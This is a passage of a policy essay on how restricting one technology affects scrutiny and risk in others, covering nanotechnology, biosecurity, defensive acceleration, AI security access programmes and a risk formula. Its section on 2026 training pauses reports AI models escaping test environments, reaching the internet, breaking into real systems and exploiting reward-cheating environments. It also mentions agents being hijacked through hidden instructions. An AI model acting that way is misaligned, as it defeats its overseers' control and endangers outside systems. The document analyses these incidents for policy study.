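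Only the second study showed any sign of distraction. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after the same correction. The third study, with 4,800 participants, found no such drop. In all conditions, people considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats this as a refutation of the distraction claim. The experiments do refute the version about public opinion, at least over the few minutes they last. But nobody in them had to give anything up, whereas an editor with one free page or a minister with one bill has to choose. Critics of catastrophe talk are mostly complaining about those choices. As with Covid-19, we can infer little about whether agendas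 are limited from evidence that worry is not.

### From modified crops to nanotechnology

Nanotechnology was the first large field to face scrutiny shaped by the fight over genetically modified (GM) crops. The ETC Group, a small campaign group based in Canada, was involved in both. In 1998, under its earlier name, RAFI, it coined the term "Terminator" for crops engineered to produce sterile seed. The following year Monsanto, the largest company in the business, promised not to sell them.

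In 2002 ETC called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. In January 2003 it published a report, *The Big Down*, in which it warned about the possible toxicity of very small particles and about "grey goo", the scenario of runaway self-replicating machines that Joy's essay had helped to make famous. That April British newspapers reported that Prince Charles also feared grey goo. In June the government asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate.

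The argument over GM crops was far from settled at the time. The European Union approved no new GM products between late 1998 and May 2004. In the summer of 2003 the British government ran a national debate called *GM Nation?*, which drew about 37,000 questionnaires, more than half from people who never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. The respondents were volunteers, and more hostile to GM crops than the general public. GM crops and nanotechnology do not seem to have been simply competing for attention, since nanotechnology still attracted it that year, and the GM dispute supplied both critics and a story about what happens when scientists ignore the public.

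Supporters of nanotechnology used the same story. In April 2003 Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, warned a US congressional committee that nanotechnology could go the way of GM food, from "wow" to "yuck". She wanted early research into its risks. In December Congress passed a law that authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years and required work on its social and environmental effects. So the scrutiny that spread from GM crops to nanotechnology came with more money for the technology.

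In their July 2004 report, the two British academies saw no case for a moratorium and treated self-replicating machines as too remote to deserve much concern. But they took the toxicity of loose nanoparticles seriously, because a substance can behave differently when its particles are very small. They recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new substances, that an independent committee assess them before companies put them in consumer products, and that factories and laboratories avoid releasing them until more was known. The report shifted scrutiny from self-replicating machines, the most frightening danger, to nanoparticle toxicity, which had the best evidence.

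Surveys suggest that ordinary people also carry their attitudes from GM crops over to nanotechnology. In a representative sample of American adults, Akin and colleagues found that people who considered GM organisms risky were more likely to want labels on products made with nanotechnology. The Genetic Literacy Project, which puts the sample at nearly 3,000, reports that people who considered GM organisms beneficial were less likely to want the labels. Shirley Ho and her colleagues in Singapore found a similar link for food containing nanoparticles, and Ho thought it might extend to other new food technologies (NTU, 2021).

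These surveys can't show that the argument over GM food caused the later opinions, because someone who dislikes all engineered food will object to both kinds even if they heard about nanotechnology first. Concern is also more likely to spread between two kinds of food than from food to chatbots, since both foods are sold in the same shops and raise the same question about labels.

### Why nanotechnology fell from view

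Nanotechnology had never drawn wide public attention. In a January 2004 poll for the academies, 29% of British adults said they had heard of it and 19% could give any definition. The alarm of 2003 was therefore mostly confined to newspapers, campaigners and officials, and by the end of the decade few newspapers were warning about grey goo.

Regulation came too late to explain this. The British government's main early measure was a voluntary scheme for companies to report on their nanomaterials, which received only about a dozen submissions in two years from 2006. The European Union adopted its first specific rules for nanomaterials in cosmetics in 2009, with labels required from 2013. It did not amend its general chemicals law to cover nanomaterials until 2018, long after public alarm had faded.

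Official scrutiny lasted longer than newspaper coverage. The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution published a report on nanomaterials in 2008, and a House of Lords committee published one on nanotechnology in food in January 2010. Specialists kept working on the subject after newspaper coverage faded, as Downs would have expected. Counting headlines would therefore exaggerate how quickly a field escapes supervision.

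Disappointment explains more, though makers of ordinary nanomaterials did reasonably well. An inventory run by a Washington research project listed 212 consumer products in March 2006 and more than 1,000 in August 2009, such as sunscreen, tennis rackets and socks containing silver particles. But the self-replicating machines that had made nanotechnology frightening did not appear. In 2004 Eric Drexler, who had coined the phrase "grey goo", and a co-author argued that useful molecular manufacturing would not need them.

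Nanotechnology also had no memorable disaster. In March 2006 about 100 people in Germany reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, and ETC repeated its call for a moratorium. Tests then found no nanoparticles in the spray. Two years later researchers reported that long carbon nanotubes could damage tissue in mice much as asbestos does. This was better evidence of danger than anything available in 2003, but it caused far less alarm.

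Some critics of nanotechnology turned to other fields. In May 2006 ETC and 37 other organisations published an open letter opposing plans for self-regulation by synthetic biologists, who design and build genetic material. In January 2007 ETC published a long report on the field. It was also campaigning against geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. ETC was a small group, so each new campaign must have left it less time for nanotechnology. But it had not won the restriction it wanted, and its attention shifted more because of new developments in science than because of restrictions on nanotechnology. Other groups stayed with nanotechnology. Friends of the Earth kept campaigning on nanoparticles in food and sunscreen, and an American organisation, the International Center for Technology Assessment, sued the FDA over them in 2011.

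The most likely explanation is that public fear of nanotechnology faded because nothing happened to sustain it, and that the departure of some critics helped. Nanotechnology is a poor example of restriction freeing scrutiny for other fields, because it was hardly restricted until the scrutiny had gone.

### From synthetic biology to AI

Earlier campaigning on nanotechnology shaped the scrutiny of synthetic biology more than any ban did. In 2007 a coalition of about 40 groups, which the International Center for Technology Assessment had helped to organise, published principles for overseeing nanotechnology. In 2012 the center helped lead a similar effort that published principles for synthetic biology, with 111 signatories. Both documents called for precaution and mandatory rules specific to the technology. Producing such a document presumably takes less work when campaigners have already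 written one and found signatories for it.

Public scrutiny does not always lead to restrictions. After the biologist Craig Venter announced in May 2010 that his team had made a bacterium with a synthetic genome, President Obama asked his bioethics commission for advice. The commission recommended continued monitoring and no moratorium.

The shift in scrutiny from synthetic biology to AI is much less direct. Public scrutiny of AI rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but no important restriction on biology had been settled shortly before then. The American funding pause on gain-of-function experiments had ended five years earlier. Many of AI's leading critics came from computer science, civil rights work or the study of existential risk, not from campaigns against biotechnology. ETC came to AI largely through biology. In 2024, it and two partner organisations published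 a critical report on the use of AI to design organisms.

People who wanted rules for AI borrowed heavily from the history of biology. AI researchers met in 2009 and again in 2017 at Asilomar, the conference centre where biologists had replaced their moratorium on recombinant DNA with graded precautions, and the 2017 meeting produced the Asilomar AI Principles. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems. The letter listed human cloning, altering the human germline, gain-of-function research and eugenics as precedents. When Anthropic introduced graded "AI Safety Levels" later that year, it said it had loosely modelled them on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms.

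These examples are better evidence that precedents spread than that restrictions cause scrutiny. AI researchers first met at Asilomar more than 30 years after the original conference, so a precedent can remain useful long after the public has forgotten the dispute that created it. A precedent can also be persuasive without being effective, as when no leading company observed the pause the letter asked for.

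Fields other than biology have also served as models for regulating AI. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested an international agency for AI like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. The European Union's AI Act, its main law on AI, borrows much of its structure from ordinary product safety rules, such as those for toys and machinery. A restriction on biotechnology adds one more example to the many that already exist.

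### Biological weapons as a reason to scrutinise AI

Concern about biology now affects AI more directly, because people fear that a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that this could become a serious danger within two or three years. President Biden's executive order that October required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

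President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but company policies and state law still addressed the same concern. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help with such weapons. OpenAI took a similar step two months later. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons.

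The subject in every case was biological weapons, and AI came under scrutiny as a possible means of making them, so attention did not have to leave biology. Similarly, the recession in Zhu's study gained attention from stories about the war because reporters connected the two.

Because of this connection, a well-designed biological restriction could reduce scrutiny of AI, even if its supporters hoped to increase it. Suppose governments required every company that sells synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences, and the checks worked well. A chatbot's instructions would then be less useful to a terrorist, and AI companies could argue with some justice that regulators should worry about them less. A narrow ban on gain-of-function experiments could instead increase scrutiny of AI, because it would do little to stop a terrorist who follows a chatbot's advice and might make the models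 that predict dangerous mutations look like a gap in the rules.

Conversely, AI may already have drawn regulators away from biosecurity. No published study appears to have measured this, but the US government's actions in 2026 suggest that any effect was not large. Although AI was getting far more political attention than a few years earlier, the government stopped funding research on fetal tissue, paused new approvals of embryonic stem cell lines and announced its ban on dangerous gain-of-function work. The first two actions have little to do with security, and all three grew out of older disputes about abortion and the origin of Covid-19. They show that officials could still act on biology, but officials may have spent less time on biosecurity than they otherwise would have.

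If work on AI and work on biosecurity crowd each other out, the effect should be easiest to see in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, a small body that handles both. In January 2025 Trump asked for an AI plan within 180 days, and the office helped to publish one almost exactly on time. His May 2025 order on dangerous biological research gave the office 90 days to revise the rules for checking orders of synthetic DNA. It missed that deadline, and the new policy on dangerous experiments was also very late.

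This pattern is consistent with competition for officials' time, but there are other explanations. The AI plan mostly listed intentions, whereas the policy on experiments had to define which research to forbid, which virologists had disputed for more than a decade. The senior official for biosecurity on the National Security Council also resigned in July 2025. The AI plan also proposed that institutions with federal research money buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that check their orders and customers, so officials working on AI had put biosecurity on their own agenda.

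## Speeding up protective technologies

Checking DNA orders, as the American AI plan proposed, works only if the supplier's software can recognise a dangerous sequence. Sandberg thinks that comparing orders with a list of known pathogens will not be enough, and that desktop machines for making DNA will also need new safeguards. Scrutiny can create demand for protective technologies like these, but people still have to invent and install them, preferably before AI makes it easy to design a virus that is on no list.

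Large sums of money can speed up a technology. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme brought the atomic bomb and the moon landing forward by a decade or more. But he considers them bad models, because each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget during a contest with a dangerous rival. Few vaccines or safety tests will get that much support, so slower and cheaper successes are more useful to study.

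### Solar power

Solar panels began as an expensive substitute for fossil fuels. Their early supporters probably worried that oil and coal would run out, and later ones about pollution and the climate. The price of a panel has fallen by about 20% each time cumulative shipments have doubled. At that rate, a 90% fall takes just over ten doublings, or a nearly 1,300-fold increase in cumulative shipments.

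This pattern makes early customers very valuable. Suppose a government orders an extra 100 megawatts of panels. If manufacturers have shipped only 100 megawatts so far, the order doubles the total and lowers the price by 20%. If they have already shipped 100,000 megawatts, the same order lowers the price by about 0.03%. Germany began guaranteeing a high price for solar electricity in 2000, when the industry was still small.

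The calculation assumes that sales cause the price to fall. But lower prices also increase sales, and some of the improvement came from research and better materials that did not depend on volume, so an extra order probably lowers the price less than the formula implies. Sandberg adds that some technologies need heavy investment before they take off, whereas research in a neglected area often makes its largest gains at the start. Money that a restriction frees would therefore achieve the most in a protective field that few people have worked on.

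By 2024 solar power was the cheapest source of new electricity in much of the world and supplied about 7% of all electricity. Fossil fuels still supplied almost 60%, and global carbon dioxide emissions reached a record. A cheap substitute makes it easier to stop building coal plants, but owners have little reason to close an existing plant while it earns more than it costs to fuel and maintain.

### Encryption ahead of quantum computers

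Much of the encryption that protects bank transfers and private messages relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers would take too long to solve, such as finding the factors of a very large number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to speed up certain calculations, could solve them. No publicly known machine is powerful enough yet, so cryptographers have had three decades to prepare. Sandberg calls this preparation a clear example of differential development.

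The US National Institute of Standards and Technology opened an international competition for quantum-resistant encryption in 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024. Large internet companies already use one of them to protect a substantial share of web traffic. Older equipment and the digital signatures that prove a website's identity will take longer to convert, and the US government aims to move its own systems by 2035.

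That may be too late for some secrets, because a spy can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them when a quantum computer arrives. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. If data must stay secret for *x* years, the switch to new encryption takes *y* years and the quantum computer is *z* years away, some of the data will be exposed when

*x* + *y* > *z*.

If a hospital needs seven years to switch to quantum-resistant encryption and its records must stay private for 20 years, it has to start switching 27 years before a quantum computer can break its current encryption. The defence therefore has to be ready decades before the danger appears, whereas in the ordering examples it only had to be ready when the danger appeared.

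Quantum-safe encryption was unusually well suited to acceleration. Sandberg says that technical fixes tend to work when they act directly on the cause of the problem, people can agree on whether they work, and they improve a standard technology that already exists. New encryption replaces the vulnerable part of existing software, and cryptographers can test a design by trying to break it. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke a design that had survived several rounds of the competition. The attack took about an hour on a single processor core, and hardly anyone depended on the design yet.

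A known threat, modest funding and a public competition were enough to get quantum-resistant encryption developed, without restricting quantum computing. Most of the cryptographers already worked on encryption, and they were not physicists displaced from quantum computing.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a similar approach to AI in 2023. His "defensive acceleration" would put much more money into technologies that protect people, such as secure software and better protection against pandemics, so that powerful AI does less harm as it spreads. It appeals to people who fear both reckless development and concentrated power, because a good defence protects its users without requiring an authority to decide who may build AI. In 2025 Buterin added that the world might also need a way to restrict AI temporarily, by cutting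 the computing power available for it by 90% or more for a year or two to gain time.

How well this works depends on whether a technology helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recommend spreading a technology widely if it favours defence and limiting it if it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe. They think biology favours attackers, because a pathogen can spread faster than anyone can develop a cure.

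Whether a tool that finds software flaws improves security depends on how quickly people install fixes. A browser such as Chrome updates often, so its makers can benefit from any such tool. Power stations and waterworks may run the same flawed program for years, because they cannot stop operating or because the company that wrote it no longer exists. An AI model that finds flaws could therefore make waterworks more vulnerable even as it makes browsers safer.

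### Early access for defenders

Companies can try to change this balance by giving defenders a model first. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company offered it to organisations that maintain important software instead of selling it to everyone. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the first partners, along with more than 40 others. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

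In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company expected many competitors to have similar models within six to twelve months, so defenders had a limited head start. It also said that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards good enough for a general release. By late August its publicly available models had filters that blocked requests such as writing malware, while selected partners used a newer model, Mythos 5, without those filters.

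OpenAI used a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra in September. The public version refused advanced requests about cyberattacks. OpenAI gave the full capabilities only to a small group of testers and planned to widen access later. The company does not appear to have published how many flaws those testers found and fixed.

Anthropic's first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that the company's partners found more than 10,000 serious software flaws in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version using an older Claude model.

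Fixing open-source software has gone much more slowly. By May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed that 91% were real, though only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Of 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, 75 had a fix. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

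The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that the company had fixed almost nothing and withheld the details outsiders would need to check its claims. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic's public ledger in November listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, or 0.6%. It had gained 11,813 findings but only 15 fixes since early September. Maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and were still assessing nine.

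The count from VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, understates what the programme has achieved. The ledger seems to cover only Anthropic's scans of open-source code, so it leaves out what partners fixed in their own products. Mozilla's 271 fixes alone exceed the ledger's total. VulnCheck found 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it could credit to Anthropic. Still, the great majority of the open-source findings remain unfixed.

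Companies with many paid engineers have done better. Microsoft had released more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, compared with about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Hackaday reported in October that the company credits AI for the volume. Microsoft was one of the first Glasswing partners, but other AI models can find flaws too, so early access to Mythos Preview may explain only part of the increase. The contrast with open-source projects suggests that the shortage is now of people to check and repair code. A restriction that freed up software engineers could ease that shortage if somebody paid them to do this work.

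Faster repairs can also help attackers, because a fix shows them where the flaw was. In November Google reported that at least one group of attackers had AI agents that could turn a newly released fix into a working attack without human help (Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026)). People who are slow to install the fix may then be in more danger than before its release. Keeping a flaw secret doesn't solve the problem, because others may find it too. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, told users that other researchers had later independently found several flaws that AI had found. They now release fixes more often instead of saving them up.

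Most software flaws never cause trouble. Of roughly 95,000 that received catalogue numbers in 2026, only about 200 had appeared by November on the American government's list of flaws that attackers use. A thousand fixes may therefore prevent fewer attacks than a single fix to a widely used program. These counts don't show whether giving defenders early access has made successful attacks rarer.

### The training pauses of 2026

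If slowing AI development frees people for safety work, some should have moved to it during the pauses that AI companies took in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved to safeguards and security from pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, or reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Product teams stopped developing most new features.

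Anthropic moved the engineers because it thought its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, not because a pause in training had left them idle. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes both the moves and the summer's pauses, but the moves came first. They started in April, as Fortune (2026) also reported, and by early summer most of the teams had already met the conditions for returning to their old jobs. At the end of July, the company disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, and it paused some of its work after that.

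If the engineers stayed for two or three months, they contributed between 25 and 38 years of work in total. That is a large addition to security, but moving them probably did little to slow the development of more powerful models, since product engineers mostly build features for customers. Moving researchers off model training matters more for slowing development, but Anthropic did not say how many researchers it moved, or how much computing power, if any.

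Anthropic's less noticed pause in April is better evidence. For about a month, the company stopped changing its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks in which models earn rewards. It had been producing them faster than it could check them, and some rewarded cheating. During the pause, the people who had built the environments tested and repaired them. The company found problems in more than 10% and did not use those again until they were fixed. The pause worked because the people it stopped already had the skills for the safety work, which involved environments they had built themselves.

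Anthropic then tried to measure how much the repairs had helped by deliberately training a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tried to escape from its test environment and attack other systems more than the company's public models did. The experiment exaggerates the benefit of the freeze, because it concentrated the worst environments in one model's training. The spring effort also paid too little attention to tests run by outside organisations, which is where the incidents disclosed in July happened.

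After the incidents, Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks and built software that detects and blocks a model's attempts to escape. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused work on its most advanced models and moved resources towards safety after one of them escaped from its test environment. In September, another OpenAI model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models for 11 days before resuming on 1 October (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

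OpenAI has put at least some computing power into protection. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models, with a great deal of computing, to attack its own containment. The agents found ways to escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI closed these routes before it resumed training. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a common tool for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February without realising that it was dangerous, but they released a new version only after OpenAI told them. The work therefore also protected people outside the company.

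These are mainly the companies' own accounts. The safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses at OpenAI in an earlier review, but had not verified OpenAI's repairs when they published their findings in October (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have said what happened to the rest of the staff and chips. The chips might have served customers or trained smaller models, and the researchers might have planned the next large one. If so, the pauses delayed the most capable models by less than their full length.

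Eleven days is also very short. In the simple model of delay, where preparation lowers AI's risk by about 10% a year, that much time would reduce a 20% risk to 19.94%. OpenAI gained more than that only if it used the time for repairs it would otherwise have postponed.

The pauses show that a company can move its staff into safety work quickly, but they are weak evidence of how a long legal restriction would affect staff. Everyone expected to go back to their old work soon, so few had reason to look for a job elsewhere. If a government stopped advanced training for five years, a company might put many of its researchers on safety, but it might also dismiss them when its income fell.

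Anthropic's conditions for ending the reassignment are worth copying. Each team had to meet a security standard before returning, so its members had a reason to finish the protective work, whereas a fixed end date encourages people to wait.

Governments could use the same idea in biology. Sandberg suggests responding to gain-of-function research by developing vaccines that work against a whole class of pathogens. A grant for a vaccine against the viruses they used to study would probably attract more virologists displaced by a ban than a grant for AI safety, because the work would be more familiar. If the government announced the grants on the same day as the ban, laboratories would have less time to lose staff.

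### Telling protection from danger

Steering people towards protective work requires knowing which work is protective, and inventors are often wrong about this. Hiram Maxim, who invented an early machine gun, claimed that it would make war impossible. Censors can be wrong too. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied how to make surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him that the work had no significant military value and let him publish it. American engineers later used his book to design a stealth bomber.

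Even with hindsight, people disagree about whether some technologies are protective. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of a shield against nuclear missiles, which protects the country that has it but could also make that country more willing to strike first, because it would have less to fear from retaliation. A force that can retaliate after a nuclear attack threatens terrible destruction, but its purpose is to deter such an attack. Brain implants might help people keep up with AI or let a government control them. A vaccine can become part of a biological attack if only the attacker's side has it.

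Nielsen found that well-informed people often thought the answer in such cases was obvious but gave opposite answers. Opinions also depend on which risks people fear most at the time. Nielsen suspects that few people would now count superintelligence as a protection against nanotechnology, as Bostrom did in 2002, when nanotechnology was the more prominent worry. Nielsen advises funders to reassess their projects regularly and to consult independent people from different backgrounds.

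Sandberg replies that an unreliable judgement can still be useful. Prediction is easier when the danger follows from what defines a technology, as with research intended to make a virus more transmissible. It is also easier when the technology improves gradually or spreads slowly enough for people to observe its effects. The threat quantum computers pose to encryption is easier to predict because it follows from a mathematical result. These conditions would not have helped Ufimtsev's censors, who failed to see that his theory had any use.

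Mythos Preview could not be classified as protective or dangerous in itself, because the skills needed to find a software flaw also help to exploit it. Anthropic says the model's strength in security comes directly from its general ability to understand and modify software. The company therefore had to decide who could use the model and for what, and it could change those decisions as it learned more. This approach suits a service that runs on the developer's own computers, but not a published book or a downloaded model, which nobody can withdraw.

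### Safety work that speeds up AI

Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more useful, which may bring dangerous systems closer. Researchers concerned about safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model over 100 times larger that wasn't. The method helped make ChatGPT a commercial success, which drew much more money into AI.

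Repairing Anthropic's training environments so that a model cannot earn rewards by cheating may likewise make it both more honest and more capable, because it then has to learn to do the task.

Suppose a project brings a reliable safety method forward by six months and dangerous AI forward by two. The method now arrives four months earlier relative to the danger, but everyone working on other protections has two months less. Whether the project is worthwhile depends on how much those other protections matter, so showing that it helps safety more than capabilities isn't enough.

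Refusing to do any safety research that might improve AI would rule out most of the useful work, since a method that makes models worse will attract few users. Preferring projects with little commercial value is more practical. Developers would build popular features anyway, but they have less reason to pay for tests that might delay a release. Sandberg similarly observes that unglamorous work is often a good sign, because others have neglected it.

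Protective research can also fail. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology retrained AI agents on a larger collection of attacks that hide malicious instructions in ordinary text. In three of four tests, the agents became easier to hijack. A funder who measured progress by the money spent on defence would miss this kind of failure.

### Whether defence can cover every danger

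In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubt that defensive acceleration could be enough even if most of its projects succeeded. They argue that if advanced AI spreads to everyone, defences have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction. Some attackers, such as suicide terrorists, do not fear punishment, so threatening retaliation will not deter them. Barnett and Scher expect some technologies, above all biological weapons, to remain much easier to use for attack than to defend against.

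Defending against every kind of attack is hard. If there were ten kinds of attack and the defence against each had an independent 95% chance of being good enough, the chance that all ten would hold would be only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Attackers can also adapt. A group that finds computer networks too well defended may turn to biology, much as engineers turn to a permitted substitute when a rule blocks their first choice.

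A defence can still be worth having if it stops only some attacks, because many attackers know only one method. A criminal who steals passwords, for example, is unlikely to start growing viruses. Barnett and Scher accept that defensive acceleration may avoid some risks in practice. Their argument counts against relying on it alone, which would be most dangerous in biology, but is weaker against combining it with restrictions on the most dangerous work.

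They prefer an international halt to advanced AI, which would have to overcome the enforcement problems that limit other bans. They also mention a more modest addition to defensive acceleration, which is to strictly control the supplies that dangerous technologies need, for example by checking DNA orders. These checks would leave vaccine laboratories open but require more government involvement than many supporters of defensive acceleration want.

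Anthropic has reached a similar position on its own technology. After its pre-release tests failed to reveal how badly its models could behave, it wrote that alignment and security must "mature faster than capabilities advance", and gave this as one reason for supporting a coordinated slowdown that outsiders could verify. By then it had moved engineers, rebuilt its training environments and given defenders early access, but it still did not think speeding up protection would be enough.

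## Calculating the net effect of a restriction

If speeding up protection is not enough, governments may have to consider restrictions. The simple formula below adds up the effects of leakage, displacement and scrutiny. It is an unpublished illustration, and nobody has tested it against data. It is most useful for finding which unknown quantities could change whether a restriction helps or harms overall.

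### The formula

Suppose a government bans part of the research in field A. Let *E* be the amount of effort the ban covers, in a common unit such as one team working for a year, and let *h*ₐ be the hazard of each unit, meaning the expected harm from it. A share *L* of the work leaks, and each leaked unit is *m* times as hazardous as before, perhaps because it continues in a less careful laboratory. A share *d*ⱼ of the effort enters another field *j*, where each extra unit has hazard *h*ⱼ. That number is negative if the newcomers do protective work. The rest of the effort goes into something harmless or stops altogether. The change in risk is then

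−*E*[*h*ₐ(1 − *mL*) − Σ *d*ⱼ*h*ⱼ] + Σ *E*ⱼΔ*h*ⱼ.

A negative result means that risk falls. The last term accounts for changes in scrutiny. *E*ⱼ is the effort already in each field, including the legal research that remains in field A, and Δ*h*ⱼ is the change in that field's hazard per unit of effort when critics and regulators watch the field more or less closely.

### A worked example

Suppose the ban covers 100 units of biology research with a hazard of 1 each, and 30% of the work leaks and becomes 1.5 times as hazardous. The leaked work has a total hazard of 45, so the ban reduces the hazard from biology by 55. If ten units of effort enter AI, each must be 5.5 times as hazardous as a unit of the banned biology to cancel that reduction, and if only two enter, each must be 27.5 times as hazardous.

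In general, the break-even hazard is *h*ₐ(1 − *mL*)/*d*, where *d* is the share that enters AI. It depends heavily on leakage.

| Share that leaks (*m* = 1.5) | Gain before displacement | Break-even hazard if 10% enter AI | Break-even hazard if 2% enter AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| 30% | 55 | 5.5 | 27.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 70% | −5 | none | none |

In the last row, the ban increases risk even if no one moves to AI. Leakage that high is possible, since American output of stem cell papers recovered to about 71% of its expected level under the federal funding limits. However, a funding limit is much easier to get around than a ban.

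Some of the people who enter AI may reduce its dangers. If nine of the ten units go into building more powerful systems, at a hazard of 2 each, and one goes into safety testing, at −10, displacement adds only 8 units of hazard and the ban still removes 47.

Changes in scrutiny can outweigh these effects. Suppose AI already has 100,000 units of effort, each with a hazard of 1. If the ban draws critics away from AI and its hazard rises by 0.1%, the added risk is 100 units, which exceeds the ban's benefit of 55. If the ban instead makes people more careful about AI and its hazard falls by 0.1%, the total benefit rises to 155 units.

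Some people's beliefs imply that AI's total hazard is a thousand times that of the banned research. Someone might believe, for example, that the banned research has a 2% chance of causing a pandemic that kills 40 million people, and that AI has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion. The expected deaths are then 800,000 and 800 million. Someone who instead put AI's risk at 0.1% would get a ratio of only ten, and scrutiny would then have to raise AI's hazard by 5.5% to cancel the ban's gain.

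A ban on a few dozen biology projects is unlikely to affect the whole AI industry much, and nobody could detect a change of 0.1%. If there is no reason to expect scrutiny of AI to rise rather than fall, the two possibilities roughly cancel, and the decision should rest on the 55 units. But if a government can influence whether scrutiny rises or falls, doing that may be worth more than perfecting the ban.

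### Estimates and guesses

There are more estimates of the banned research's hazard than of any other part of the calculation. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) uses a rate of two infections per 1,000 laboratory-years in American high-security laboratories. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have a nearly 20% chance of infecting at least one worker. The paper puts the chance that an influenza infection spreads widely at 10% or more, so each laboratory-year has at least a 0.02% chance of starting a pandemic. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate estimate of about 2.5% over five years for 14 laboratories, or nearly 0.04% per laboratory-year.

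Other experts' estimates of the probability of a pandemic differ by a factor of more than a million. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, quotes an estimate by Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby of 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year, though their lowest probability times their lowest death toll is 200. Ron Fouchier, who ran some of the disputed influenza experiments, allowed for his laboratory's special precautions and expected one pandemic every 33 billion years.

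Less partisan estimates still span a wide range. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the yearly chance of a pandemic from American accidents in this research at 0.002% to 0.1%. The paper doubles this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies it by four because it assumes that a quarter of the research is American. Multiplying by four treats foreign laboratories as equally dangerous, which sets *m* at 1. Lipsitch and Galvani thought American standards were relatively strict, which suggests that *m* is above 1, but they did not give a number.

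The Gryphon estimate spans a factor of 50. If *h*ₐ were 50 times lower, the ban in the example would remove only 1.1 units of risk. Ten units of effort entering AI would cancel that reduction if each had a hazard of 0.11.

Estimates of a field's total risk cannot replace *h*ₐ. For example, *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports estimates of 2% and 3% for an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic over roughly a century. Those figures include the risk from future terrorists as well as from today's laboratories, so dividing them by current research effort would give a meaningless number.

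| Input | Basis | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard of the banned work, *h*ₐ | Laboratory accidents and outbreak models | Estimated, with extreme disagreement |
| Leakage, *L* | Publications under the stem cell limits | Estimated for a funding limit, not for a ban |
| Relative hazard of leaked work, *m* | Differences in national safety standards | Guess |
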